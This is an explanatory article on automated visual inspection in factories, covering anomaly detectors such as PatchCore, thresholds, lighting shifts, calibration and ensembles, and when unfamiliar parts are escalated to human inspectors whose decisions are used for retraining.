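# Human fallback in automated visual inspection: sending unfamiliar parts to inspectors and retraining on their decisions

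## How an automated inspection line works and where the inspector comes in

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to determine whether a manufactured part is acceptable. Factories use it on circuit boards, glass bottles, pharmaceutical tablets and many other products. In many plants, the software classifies the parts it can handle reliably, a human inspector looks at the others, and engineers use the inspector's decisions to train the next version.

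Manufacturers have introduced machine vision systematically since the 1970s, though inspection by eye remains common, according to *Generative AI in Industrial Machine Vision* (2024). The early systems followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) describes how these systems compared each product with an ideal pattern drawn up by experts, who had to reprogram the system when a new defect appeared or the process changed.

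Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, describe the usual inspection process for circuit boards. After soldering, an optical inspection machine measures each joint and compares the result with limits set by a test engineer. If any joint falls outside the limits, the board goes to a manual inspection station, where an operator decides whether the flagged joints are actually defective. Otherwise, the board moves on. Engineers set the limits cautiously, so many flagged boards turn out to be fine. The trade calls these "false calls". In the dataset they used, about 99% of the flagged joints were false calls.

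The station also produced a human label for everything the machine flagged. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) uses circuit-board data in which the flagged pins have the machine's label, an operator's label and a repair label. When factories began using deep learning in the 2010s, models could be trained on records like these. Some plants now put a learned model between the optical machine and the manual station to filter out some of the false calls. Others replace the written rules entirely with a learned model.

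### One part through the loop

A stamped metal bracket, for example, moves along a conveyor belt under lamps that bring out scratches and dents, and a camera photographs it. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) lists the usual variations: a turntable for parts that need viewing from all sides, a robotic arm for complicated shapes, and a depth camera for defects in shape rather than surface. The photograph goes to a model, which returns a score that is higher the more defective the part looks. Software compares the score with a threshold that engineers set beforehand. The line then accepts the bracket, rejects it, or escalates it, meaning an inspector decides.

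The inspector decides what happens to this bracket. The decision is also stored with the photograph as a label, and engineers can add both to the training data for the next model version.

*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) describes a loop of this kind that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs for silicon sensors. A motorised stage moves each sensor under a microscope camera, which takes a few hundred pictures. The model divides every picture into small patches and flags the whole picture if any patch looks suspicious. An inspector then sees all the flagged pictures mixed with 10% of the ones the model passed, and confirms, rejects or adds to the model's markings. The passed pictures are an audit sample for finding out what the model missed. The CERN team also included them because it expected that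 inspectors who saw only flagged pictures would tend to approve every flag. On 5,030 pictures from fifteen sensors, the model flagged about 15% and found 97.5% of the anomalous ones, missing twelve.

The team later retrained the model with about twice as many anomalous patches and compared the two versions on separate pictures. The retrained model found 96.3% of the 136 anomalous pictures, up from 94.9%, but that is a gain of only two pictures and so weak evidence of improvement. False flags fell from 15.0% to 12.2% of the 754 normal pictures, or by about twenty, which is somewhat better evidence that the new labels helped.

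### Two kinds of model

A defect classifier learns from labelled examples of good parts and known defect types, then assigns each new part to one of those classes. It can work very well where there are enough examples, but defect examples are hard to get because a well-run line produces few defects and an expert has to mark each one. CERN's classifier had 902,496 normal patches to learn from and only 1,465 anomalous ones, which the team expanded to 8,790 by rotating, flipping and brightening them. The classifier also recognises only the categories in its training data, however many examples of each it has. Cheng and colleagues call this closed-set detection. The classifier has to assign a defect of any other type to one of its existing classes, so it may label the part "good".

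An anomaly detector is trained only on images of good parts and scores how much a new part differs from them. Good parts are plentiful, nobody has to list the possible defects in advance, and a defect that has never occurred before can still score high. However, a part can differ from the training images without being defective.

Some systems, such as CERN's, combine an autoencoder with a classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. CERN's was trained on 16,000 normal pictures, so it rebuilds anomalies badly. On its own, it missed 27% of anomalous patches and flagged 37% of normal ones, so the team passes the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures to the classifier, which makes the final decision.

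### How PatchCore scores a part

PatchCore, introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021), is the anomaly detector that researchers most often use as a reference point. It starts with a neural network already trained to recognise ordinary objects in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. From the middle layers it takes features, which are lists of numbers describing the texture and structure around each position in the image. The last layers are less suitable because they specialise in everyday objects and retain less information about where a small flaw is. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) uses a version that represents each image as a grid of 28 by 28 patches, 784 in all, with 1,536 numbers describing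 each patch.

To set up the detector, engineers pass the good training images through the network and store the patch features in a memory bank. Two or three hundred images produce some 200,000 entries, which is slow to search, so PatchCore thins the bank. It repeatedly selects the patch farthest from those already selected, until it has kept perhaps 1% of the patches. This rule tends to keep rare but legitimate appearances that random thinning tends to lose.

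A new part then goes through the same network. For each of its patches *p*, PatchCore finds the nearest patch *m* in the memory bank *M*, and the largest of these distances is the part's basic score:

$$s^*(x) = \max_{p \in P(x)} \; \min_{m \in M} \lVert p - m \rVert_2$$

Here *P(x)* is the set of patches in image *x*. A bracket that matches the bank everywhere except at one scratch gets the scratch's score. This makes sense because one bad patch is enough to make a part bad. Roth and colleagues multiply the distance by a factor below 1. The factor is closer to 1 when the matching good patch is unusual in the bank, so a part that resembles only a rare kind of good part scores a little higher. Abbas and colleagues leave this factor out and average the distances to the nine nearest bank patches, so that one odd entry matters less. Because the bank is a plain list of good patches, engineers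 can extend it without retraining the network, by adding patches from parts that an inspector has cleared.

### Threshold, escapes and false rejects

A defective part that the line accepts is an escape (Pfab and Rothering say "slip"). A good part that the line rejects or flags as defective is a false reject. Raising the threshold produces more escapes and fewer false rejects, and lowering it does the opposite. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) notes that false rejects slow production and reduce operators' confidence, while filtering alarms too aggressively may suppress genuine defects.

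Abbas and colleagues set the threshold at the score that 90% of the good training images stay below. This needs no defective examples, which is convenient on a new line. It also flags roughly one good part in ten, and perhaps more, because the images used to build the bank tend to score lower against it than new images do.

Researchers usually report AUROC, a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. On MVTec AD, a widely used benchmark of fifteen object and texture categories, PatchCore reached 0.991, and 0.996 in a larger configuration.

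AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one defective and one good part, in which the defective part gets the higher anomaly score. The number of wrong decisions depends on the threshold and on how common defects are. Abbas and colleagues misread AUROC as accuracy when they convert a value of 99.6% into 200 misclassified images out of 50,000 a day. Roth and colleagues counted the wrong decisions for the version with an AUROC of 0.991. At the threshold with the best F1 score, a measure that balances missed defects against false alarms, 42 of 1,725 test images were misclassified. That is 2.4%, compared with the 0.9% implied by reading AUROC as accuracy. Finding that threshold requires knowing which images show defects, which a factory does not know in advance.

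Two lines with the same AUROC can behave quite differently. For example, two lines might each inspect 50,000 parts, 50 of them defective. On the first line, 500 good parts score higher than every defect, and every defect scores higher than the remaining good parts. The AUROC is 0.99, but the line cannot catch any defects without also flagging those 500 good parts. On the second line, 49 defects score higher than every good part, and the last defect scores in the middle of the good parts. The AUROC is also 0.99, but this line can catch 49 defects with no false rejects.

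### Why accuracy misleads when defects are rare

Accuracy, the share of parts that the model decides correctly, has a worse problem. Three models inspecting the same 50,000 parts, 50 of them defective, illustrate it. One model accepts every part. The other two each catch 90% of the defects, but one flags 1% of the good parts and the other flags 0.1%.

| | Accepts every part | Catches 90%, flags 1% of good parts | Catches 90%, flags 0.1% of good parts |
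|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 0 | about 545 | about 95 |
| Real defects among the flags | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| False rejects | 0 | about 500 | about 50 |
| Escapes | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 98.99% | 99.89% |

The model that flags nothing has the highest accuracy but misses every defect. The scores in the middle column look respectable, but only about 8% of the brackets that model flags are defective, so an inspector sees eleven good brackets for each bad one.

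The same thing happens on real data. When Pfab and Rothering tested models for clearing false calls, they included a dummy model that labels everything a false call. It reached 99.2% accuracy and beat four of the five trained models, although in use it would have passed every real defect. They argue for measuring what matters to the plant, which in their case is volume reduction (the share of false calls the model clears from the inspector's queue) and slip rate (the share of real defects it lets through). They aimed for a volume reduction of at least 40% and a slip rate of at most 1%.

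Whether results carry over from one line to another also depends on how often defects occur. At CERN, about 62% of the flagged pictures showed a real anomaly, far more than 8%, but roughly 9% of all the CERN pictures were anomalous. With the same error rates on 50,000 parts containing 50 defects, the model would flag 49 of the defects and some 3,100 good parts, so under 2% of its flags would be real. The defect rate in MVTec AD is even less typical of a factory, with defects in about 73% of its test images.

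### Four kinds of difficult part

Several quite different things can make a bracket hard for the model, and people often lump them together.

The bracket may have a new type of defect, such as a crack when the training data held only scratches and dents. The line should reject it. Or it may have a harmless new appearance, such as a darker shade because the supplier changed the coating. The line should accept it. Or the bracket may be the same as ever but the imaging conditions have changed, because a lamp has aged or somebody has knocked the camera. Then the station needs repair, and until that is done, every part that passes through may look abnormal, even if it is sound. Benchmarks have begun to include changes in imaging conditions. According to *SuperAD* (2025), MVTec AD 2 shows each scene under at least four lighting conditions, including underexposed and overexposed.

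A part can be borderline without being unfamiliar. For example, a bracket might have a scratch that is close to the maximum acceptable length but of a type that the training data covers well.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, calls the two cases novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection. In novelty rejection, the model declines because the input is unlike its training data, whether through a gap in that data, a broken sensor or gradual drift. A part with a crack or a new coating, or one photographed under a failing lamp, is unfamiliar in this sense. In ambiguity rejection, the model declines because it cannot recover the right answer from the input, for example when good and defective parts overlap, as with a borderline scratch. New examples can make an unfamiliar coating familiar, but more photographs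 of the same sort will not help if they do not show what separates an acceptable scratch from an unacceptable one. Abbassi and colleagues further divide unfamiliar parts into those with new defects and those from new imaging domains, such as a different background, blur or illumination.

An anomaly score does not show why a part looks unusual. A cracked bracket, a newly coated one and a badly lit one can all receive the same high score, but the right response is to scrap the first, ship the second and fix the lamp for the third. Choosing the right response takes knowledge of the product and the line, which the inspector can supply.

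The twelve pictures that the CERN model missed give a rough idea, at least on one line, of how many misses involve unfamiliar anomalies. Two showed novel anomalies. The other ten showed light scratches and small dust particles, which were faint examples of types that were in the model's training data. A system that escalated only unfamiliar pictures would probably not have sent those ten to an inspector.

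## How models fail on parts absent from the training data

On unfamiliar parts, a classifier tends to give new defects familiar labels, while an anomaly detector tends to flag harmless changes. It can also miss a defect if each piece of the defect looks normal on its own. Both models depend on the lighting and camera setup staying the same as in the training images.

### New defects under familiar labels

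A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ that it knows. Most classifiers then convert these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". Suppose the bracket model knows the classes "good", "scratch" and "dent", and a cracked bracket gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The formula gives "good" a probability of about 94%. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same result, because only the differences between the scores matter. Low scores for all three classes might have indicated that the bracket resembles none of them, but the formula discards that information. An unusual picture can also produce larger raw scores than the training pictures did. With scores of 8, 2 and 0, the probability of "good" rises to 99.7%, even though the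 evidence that the bracket is good is no stronger.

The consequences depend on which wrong label the crack gets. If the model labels it a scratch, the line still rejects the bracket, but engineers may waste time looking for a cause of scratches. If the model labels the bracket good, the crack is an escape, and a rule that escalates only low-confidence parts will not stop it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* that new types of defect keep appearing in chip factories because layouts, materials and processes keep changing.

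To measure how often classifiers mislabel new defects, researchers have to withhold some defect types from training. *UniSpector* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at the battery maker LG Energy Solution, presents such a benchmark, built from seven public datasets with 360 defect types. The team withheld about a quarter of the types in four of the datasets and kept the other three entirely for testing. However, they tested ordinary closed-set detectors only with every type in the training data, and these models did very well. The results therefore don't show how often such a model would call a withheld defect good, or with what confidence. The failure follows from how the classifier works, but how often it happens on a real line is much less certain.

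### Harmless changes that trigger the alarm

If a supplier switches to a darker coating, every patch of a bracket moves away from PatchCore's memory bank. A sound bracket that used to score 1.0 might now score 1.5, and with a threshold of 1.3 the line will flag it and every other bracket with that coating. A much smaller change, such as a new stamp or a drop of oil in one corner, can have the same effect because the score comes from a single patch.

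Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, provide indirect evidence of how much harmless variation worsens defect detection. They took eight good images from the new conditions and measured how their features differed at each image position. They then removed those differences from the features of all the images before PatchCore compared them. On MVTec AD 2, which includes lighting that the training images lack, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6%. The correction used no defective examples and no retraining, so harmless variation probably caused a good share of the original errors.

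The same correction gained only 2.2 points on AeBAD-S, a set of aircraft-engine blade images with changes in background, illumination and viewpoint. Apparently, either eight good images do not capture every kind of harmless change, or other difficulties matter more on this dataset. PatchCore's score fell by 0.3 points on one dataset without deliberate shifts and rose by 4.0 on another.

### Defects of arrangement

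Some defects, called logical anomalies, break a rule about the part as a whole. A bag of screws may lack a washer, or a bottle of cherry juice may have a picture of an orange on its label. These are difficult for PatchCore because it compares each patch with the entire memory bank, regardless of where on the part the stored patches came from. For example, the cable category of MVTec AD includes test images with swapped cables. A patch from the middle of a misplaced cable closely matches a stored patch of the same sort of cable in its proper place, so its distance is small.

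The detector may still detect a swapped cable, since a patch's features also carry some information about its surroundings, and the border between two cables that never normally touch may stand out. Newer methods perform very well on this category. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) retrained a detector that extracts the typical normal features of each picture and tries to rebuild the picture from them. That detector reached an AUROC of 100.0% on the cable images, including those with swapped cables.

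Rules that span a whole scene are harder. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) tested several detectors on MVTec LOCO, a benchmark built for logical anomalies. In one of its five categories, a tray has 15 compartments, and each should hold exactly one pushpin. A second pushpin is a defect even if both pins are perfect. PatchCore's AUROC averaged 75.4% over the five categories. CSAD and SALAD, which also model which components are present and how they fit together, reached 97.7% and 96.4%. So engineers can largely solve the problem on clean images by choosing a detector designed for it.

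A detector may also miss a defect that is too small to change the features much. Liang and Osorio Rivera set a threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of the good images in MVTec AD. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects, 63.6% scored above it, so the detector would have missed about a third, even though its average AUROC was 99.7%. Some of those misses may have come from using one threshold for fifteen quite different products.

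### Changed lighting and an unchanged threshold

Engineers set the threshold from scores measured under the original lamps, and it stays the same as the lamps age. Suppose good brackets used to score between 1 and 2 and defective ones between 3 and 4, with the threshold at 2.5. If dimmer light adds 2 to every score, the system flags every good bracket. The defective brackets now score between 5 and 6, still above all the good ones, so moving the threshold to 4.5 would separate the two groups again. But if the dim light hides some scratches in shadow, or raises the scores of good brackets more than those of defective ones, the two ranges can overlap, and then no threshold can separate them.

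Efe and Temizel measured the two effects separately. They randomly assigned each MVTec LOCO test image to one of seven conditions. One left the image unchanged, three darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, and three shrank it by 5%, 10% or 15%, as if the camera had moved back. None of these changes makes a good product defective. They calculated one AUROC for the whole mixture, which resembles a production line with a single threshold, and another for each changed condition. A drop within a single condition means that the detector has become worse at ranking defective parts above good ones. The further drop when the conditions are mixed comes mainly from scores that shift with the lighting or framing.

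| AUROC on MVTec LOCO | Clean images | Mixed conditions | Points lost within a condition | Further points lost by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% | 7.1 | 2.6 |

The two best detectors on clean images lost the most. At the strongest settings, both gave most good images a higher score than the typical defective image had received under normal conditions. Separate thresholds for each condition would recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's. The only real remedy for CSAD is to keep the lamps and camera as they were.

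In *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that altered images also made models much worse at ranking scratches, dents and similar defects above normal images. They digitally altered the MVTec AD test images at the highest of five severity levels and scored each kind of change separately. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 98.8% on the original images to 91.9% with changed brightness, 91.2% with blur, 80.2% with noise and 60.9% with altered contrast. They attribute the low contrast score to defects becoming hard to see, which on a factory line would let defective parts through as well as cause false rejects. They also note that anomaly scores rise unevenly across image patches, so subtracting a constant would not restore the original ranking.

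These experiments compare the same images before and after a change, so the change must have caused the drop. But the changes are artificial. Real low light adds sensor noise and uneven illumination, which Efe and Temizel did not simulate. They also cite a warning in the paper on RobustAD, a 2025 benchmark with real changes in imaging conditions, that a detector's robustness to artificial shifts may not carry over to real ones.

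### Why scores fall from one benchmark to the next

Comparisons between benchmarks use real photographs and show larger drops. In results Han and colleagues collected, PatchCore's image AUROC is 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on AeBAD-S. Its localisation score, AU-PRO, falls from 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. AU-PRO measures how well the detector's heat map covers each defective region while wrongly marking at most 30% of normal pixels.

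These gaps are poor estimates of how much changed conditions lower the scores, because the products and defects change too. Smaller defects or more varied good parts would lower the scores even under the same lighting. Scores also depend on the test procedure. When Han and colleagues ran PatchCore on AeBAD-S, they got 64.1%, about seven points below the published figure for the same method and dataset.

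A fairer test keeps the products and defect types the same and varies only the imaging. Han and colleagues report that such comparisons confirm a substantial drop in performance when the viewpoint changes in AeBAD-S and when the lighting is unfamiliar in MVTec AD 2. Liang and Osorio Rivera's detector had an AUROC of 63.4% on MVTec AD 2 as a whole, against 99.7% on MVTec AD. On the MVTec AD 2 test images taken under regular lighting, the detector still reached only 68.2%, so most of the 36-point gap was present even without a lighting change. Underexposure lowered AUROC by another 4.0 points, while overexposure did not lower it.

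That 4-point loss is bigger than it seems, since a detector at 68.2% starts only about 18 points above chance. The loss is also uncertain, because each comparison used a single training run, with 15 defective and 4 to 12 good images per product.

Lighting has a clearer effect on the localisation scores for the benchmark's hidden test images. One hidden set has regular lighting, and the other has lighting drawn at random for each image. With a stricter limit of 5% on wrongly marked pixels, PatchCore fell from 41.9% under regular lighting to 35.8% under random lighting, and Liang and Osorio Rivera's detector fell from 34.5% to 28.5%. EfficientAD, tested at a lower image resolution, fell from 30.8% to 19.2%. Still, most of the fall from MVTec AD to MVTec AD 2 seems to come from harder products and defects, so steady lighting alone would not bring scores up to 99%.

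### Nineteen detectors on reflective metal parts

Benchmark images, unlike factory data, have also been chosen and cleaned for research. Efe and Temizel cite a 2025 study by Baitieva and colleagues in which detectors that were almost perfect on MVTec AD did worse on real production data. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison using BowTie, a set of photographs of shiny metal parts from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some of the defects are microscopic, and scratch-like gouges can blend into the reflections.

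The researchers sorted the images into three colour profiles and ran 19 anomaly detectors on each. They reported macro F1, which averages the F1 score for good parts with the F1 score for defective ones. They chose the threshold on one set of images and applied it unchanged to another. They also gave the F1 score for defects alone, so the number of parts each detector got right can be calculated. The table gives that number for three of the detectors.

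| Macro F1, with defects caught and good parts flagged | Profile 1 (17 defective, 38 good) | Profile 2 (10 defective, 39 good) | Profile 3 (21 defective, 37 good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.817 (14 caught, 6 flagged) | 0.500 (9 caught, 23 flagged) | 0.820 (18 caught, 7 flagged) |
| CFlow | 0.863 (12 caught, 1 flagged) | 0.170 (10 caught, 39 flagged) | 0.721 (18 caught, 13 flagged) |
| EfficientAD | 0.872 (14 caught, 3 flagged) | 0.760 (10 caught, 10 flagged) | 0.716 (16 caught, 11 flagged) |

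On the second profile, CFlow flagged every part. PatchCore caught nine of the ten defects but also flagged more than half the good parts. EfficientAD, which had the best score of the 19 detectors, still flagged a quarter of the good parts. Performance therefore collapsed because of false rejects, and an inspector checking the parts flagged by such a model would have to inspect most of the parts.

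Each test set contains only 10 to 21 defects, so the number of escapes is weak evidence of which detector is safest. On the second profile, one more miss would change the detection rate by ten percentage points. PatchCore's false rejects rose from 6 of 38 to 23 of 39, an increase too large to explain by chance differences in which good parts were in the test set. The increase could still come from a threshold that was poorly set by chance, because the images used to set it on that profile also included only ten defects.

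Small technical choices affected the results almost as much as the profile did. Enlarging the input from 256 to 448 pixels a side raised PatchCore's macro F1 on the second profile by 0.271. Converting the images to greyscale lowered CFlow's macro F1 by 0.440 on the first profile and raised it by 0.558 on the second. The supposedly good training images, which the researchers later audited, may also have caused some of the errors.

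In the BowTie results in the table, each detector was trained and tested on images of the same profile, so the drop on the second profile was not caused by a change in conditions after training. The results show that a detector's performance on one set of parts is a poor guide to its performance on a similar set, even after retraining. They come from a fixed collection of photographs and do not measure how many defects escape on a running line.

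### General-purpose models on unseen defects

Models trained on broad collections of images and text might avoid some of these problems, since they can inspect products that were not in their training data. AnomalyCLIP, a 2024 detector, compares an image with general descriptions of normal and damaged objects. Han and colleagues tested two versions of it on MVTec AD 2 and got AUROCs of 52.5% and 58.3%, not far above chance. On AeBAD-S, the same versions scored 78.9% and 75.2%, well above PatchCore's 64.1%. AnomalyCLIP may do better there because it does not compare new images with stored pictures of blades, so a new background or viewpoint does not produce a mismatch. It also has no information about a product's rules, and in Efe and Temizel's test it reached only 57.3% on logical anomalies.

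A detector trained on many industrial products may still perform poorly on new ones. Liang and Osorio Rivera applied a version of their detector trained on 30 products to others without adjustment. It scored 69.2% on the MVTec AD benchmark and 51.5% on VisA. After they retrained about 5% of its parameters on defect-free images of the new products, the scores rose to 98.2% and 94.4%. A factory may therefore gain more from a modest number of defect-free images of its own product than from a much larger collection of images of other products.

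More recent vision-language models can also explain what they find. *GenAU* (July 2026) presents a model that detects whether an image has a defect, gives its location and type, and explains the result. The paper reports competitive detection on three benchmarks without training on their products. Identifying the type is still difficult because defects with the same label can look quite different across products. For example, a missing cable leaves an obvious gap, while a missing LED can blend into the board. Defects that depend on the whole product also remain unsolved because the model has no information about what the product should contain.

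Efe and Temizel supply that knowledge in writing. A person describes the correct product, GPT-5 proposes 20 ways a product could violate the description, and an image generator edits photographs of good products to show these defects. A person then removes the failed edits, and a classifier learns to distinguish the rest from the originals. Trained without any darkened or shrunken images, it scored 93.2% on clean MVTec LOCO images and 92.5% under the mixed conditions where CSAD's score had fallen to 68.1%. This is a strong result, but it covers only two artificial shifts. Efe and Temizel did not separately test real defects outside the 20 proposed types, on which a classifier would probably struggle.

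Another approach is to show the model a few pictures of a new defect when it appears, without retraining it. *Beyond CLIP* (October 2026) tests a general-purpose decision model on 1,028 images from five applications, giving it written descriptions of the classes and reference images that include defective parts. The test images are new to the model, but someone has already described the classes.

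Kim and colleagues' benchmark gives a better idea of how models handle new defect types. It used AP50, a score out of 100 for finding defects, which counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Two general models that search for a defect by its written name averaged below 10, even after further training on other defects. The team's own model, UniSpector, works from up to five example pictures of each type. It scored 69.1 on withheld types from Real-IAD, a large dataset whose other types it had trained on. It scored 90.0 after training on all the Real-IAD types, though on different test images. On the three datasets it had not trained on, it scored between 14.1 and 32.8.

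UniSpector makes it quicker to add a new type of defect once an inspector has found one, because one to three example images were usually enough to reach its best performance. It does not help find the first instance, such as the first cracked bracket, which has to be noticed some other way. The benchmark also leaves out images of good parts, so its scores do not measure how many good parts the model would wrongly reject.

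## Detecting that a part is unfamiliar

An inspector sees an unfamiliar part, such as the first cracked bracket, only if the system flags it. Flagging parts whose predicted class has a low probability takes the least extra computation, because the classifier already computes that probability. Engineers can also compare the predictions of several models, measure how far an image lies from the training images, or train a separate model to recognise familiar images. Each method misses some unfamiliar parts. A slow change, such as a lamp ageing, may be detectable only when scores are averaged over many parts.

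### Calibrated class probability

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 brackets it labels with 80% confidence, about 80 should have the correct label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated and tend to be too confident. One 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

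The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single number *T* before the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers fit *T* on labelled images that the network did not train on, choosing the value that makes the correct labels most probable overall. A *T* above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together. For example, a bracket with raw scores of 8, 2 and 0 has a 99.7% probability of being good without scaling and 94% with *T* = 2. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing every score by the same number does not change which is highest. Scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

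However, temperature scaling does little to separate unfamiliar parts from familiar ones. If a model has only two classes, "good" and "defective", scaling does not change the order of parts by confidence, so a limit on calibrated confidence sends the inspector the same parts as a suitably chosen limit on the original confidence. With more than two classes the order can change somewhat, but *T* is still the same for every part and contains no information about whether a particular part is familiar.

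### Why calibration does not carry over

Calibration describes an average over a population of parts. Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to fit *T* and the images the model later classifies come from the same distribution. Suppose that 95% of familiar brackets labelled with 95% confidence are labelled correctly. The model could still label every bracket in a cracked batch "good" with 95% confidence and be wrong each time. The calibration data would not reveal this because it contained no cracked brackets.

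*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) describes tests of models on a standard set of small photographs. As the researchers skewed the images more strongly, the models' predictions became less certain, but not by enough, and every model's calibration error rose. Ovadia (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, had already found in a large comparison that the usual methods of calibrating a trained model fall short under such shifts.

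A confidence limit set on familiar images can miss most of a classifier's errors in production. Abbassi and colleagues applied temperature scaling to two classifiers, one for the print on popsicle sticks and one for glass bottles, and set a confidence limit for each on familiar images. When they applied the limits to production images, the share of images that were misclassified but still passed rose from 3.3% to 16.6% for the sticks and from 3.8% to 30.5% for the bottles. On the bottle line, the limit stopped only about 10 of some 149 wrong predictions.

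Experts traced the failures on the sticks to a damaged ink dispenser, which smudged the print in a way not seen in the training images. On the bottle line, ambient light had changed the exposure and a new defect, an open mark in the bottle's body, had appeared. The production images came from periods when the models were performing badly, so the figures are weak evidence about an ordinary week, although a plant most needs the limit to work during such periods.

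Some methods improve calibration under shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared calibration methods on eight tasks, including X-rays, tissue slides and wildlife photographs. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the calibration set, though this often worsened calibration on familiar images. None of the tasks involved manufactured parts, and the classes stayed the same while the scanner, location or population changed. The results are therefore more relevant to a failing lamp than to a new type of defect, for which a classifier that names defect types has no correct label.

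### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually on the same images but from different random starting points. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar parts, but they may disagree on unfamiliar parts because the training images don't constrain their answers there. A Bayesian neural network produces a similar effect with one network by giving some of its weights a range of possible values. It processes each image several times, drawing new values for those weights each time, and the spread of its answers serves the same purpose as disagreement within an ensemble.

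Disagreement can separate two situations that have the same average probability. Suppose four networks inspect two brackets. For a bracket with a borderline scratch, each network gives "good" a probability of 50%. For a bracket with an unfamiliar coating, two networks give 95% and two give 5%. The average is 50% both times. Researchers often separate the two using entropy, *H*, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have 50% each:

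$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

Here *M* is the number of networks, *p<sub>m</sub>* holds the class probabilities from network *m*, and *p̄* is their average. Both brackets have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For the scratched bracket, all of it comes from the individual networks' uncertainty. For the coated bracket, the individual networks' uncertainty averages 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the networks.

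The evidence for ensembles is fairly good. Ovadia found that some methods that average over models performed surprisingly well under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, and did best under shift when each network was calibrated before averaging.

Networks trained on the same images can miss the same defects. If all five networks in an ensemble started from the same pretrained weights and their training never required detecting hairline cracks, all five may classify a cracked bracket as good, with neither low confidence nor disagreement to show that the part is unfamiliar.

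### Ambiguity and ignorance call for different responses

Researchers call uncertainty "aleatoric" when it comes from ambiguity, as with a borderline scratch, and "epistemic" when it comes from ignorance, as with a new coating. More training images of the same kind can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, as explained in the first section.

When the image of a scratch on a bracket is ambiguous, an inspector can pick up the bracket and measure the scratch, but a lasting fix would be a sharper camera or a clearer rule about acceptable scratches. When a bracket has a coating that was not in the model's training data, the inspector's decision is much more valuable as a label, because the next thousand brackets may have the same coating. If the system sends both brackets to the inspector with the same warning, engineers cannot tell from the warning whether to improve the camera or collect more labels.

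The distinction also depends on the equipment, since a scratch that is ambiguous at one resolution may be easy to judge at another. The estimates depend on the models as well. When networks agree on a wrong answer, they produce a low estimate of ignorance.

### The Philips shaver study

In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) tested a Bayesian network and an ensemble of five networks on printing defects on Philips electric shavers. They had only 10 to 15 real training images of each defect, so they added synthetic ones to reach 50, 100 or 500 per class. The Bayesian network drew random weights only in its final stages, so each pass used the same early features.

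The test set contained 24 real images, eight each of fingerprints, smudges and interrupted print. The best Bayesian model classified 20 of them correctly (an accuracy of 0.833), and the best ensemble classified 18 correctly. A difference of two images is too small to show which method is better. The 95% confidence interval for the Bayesian model's accuracy runs from about 64% to 93%.

On an easier task with only fingerprints and smudges, both methods classified all 16 test images correctly. The Bayesian model's ignorance estimate was 0.00 at all three training sizes because its repeated passes agreed on every image. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues attribute the zeros to the estimation method and the small test set, and caution against reading them as an absence of uncertainty. A low estimate makes sense for familiar defects that the model classifies correctly, but these results don't show whether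 it would rise for an unfamiliar one.

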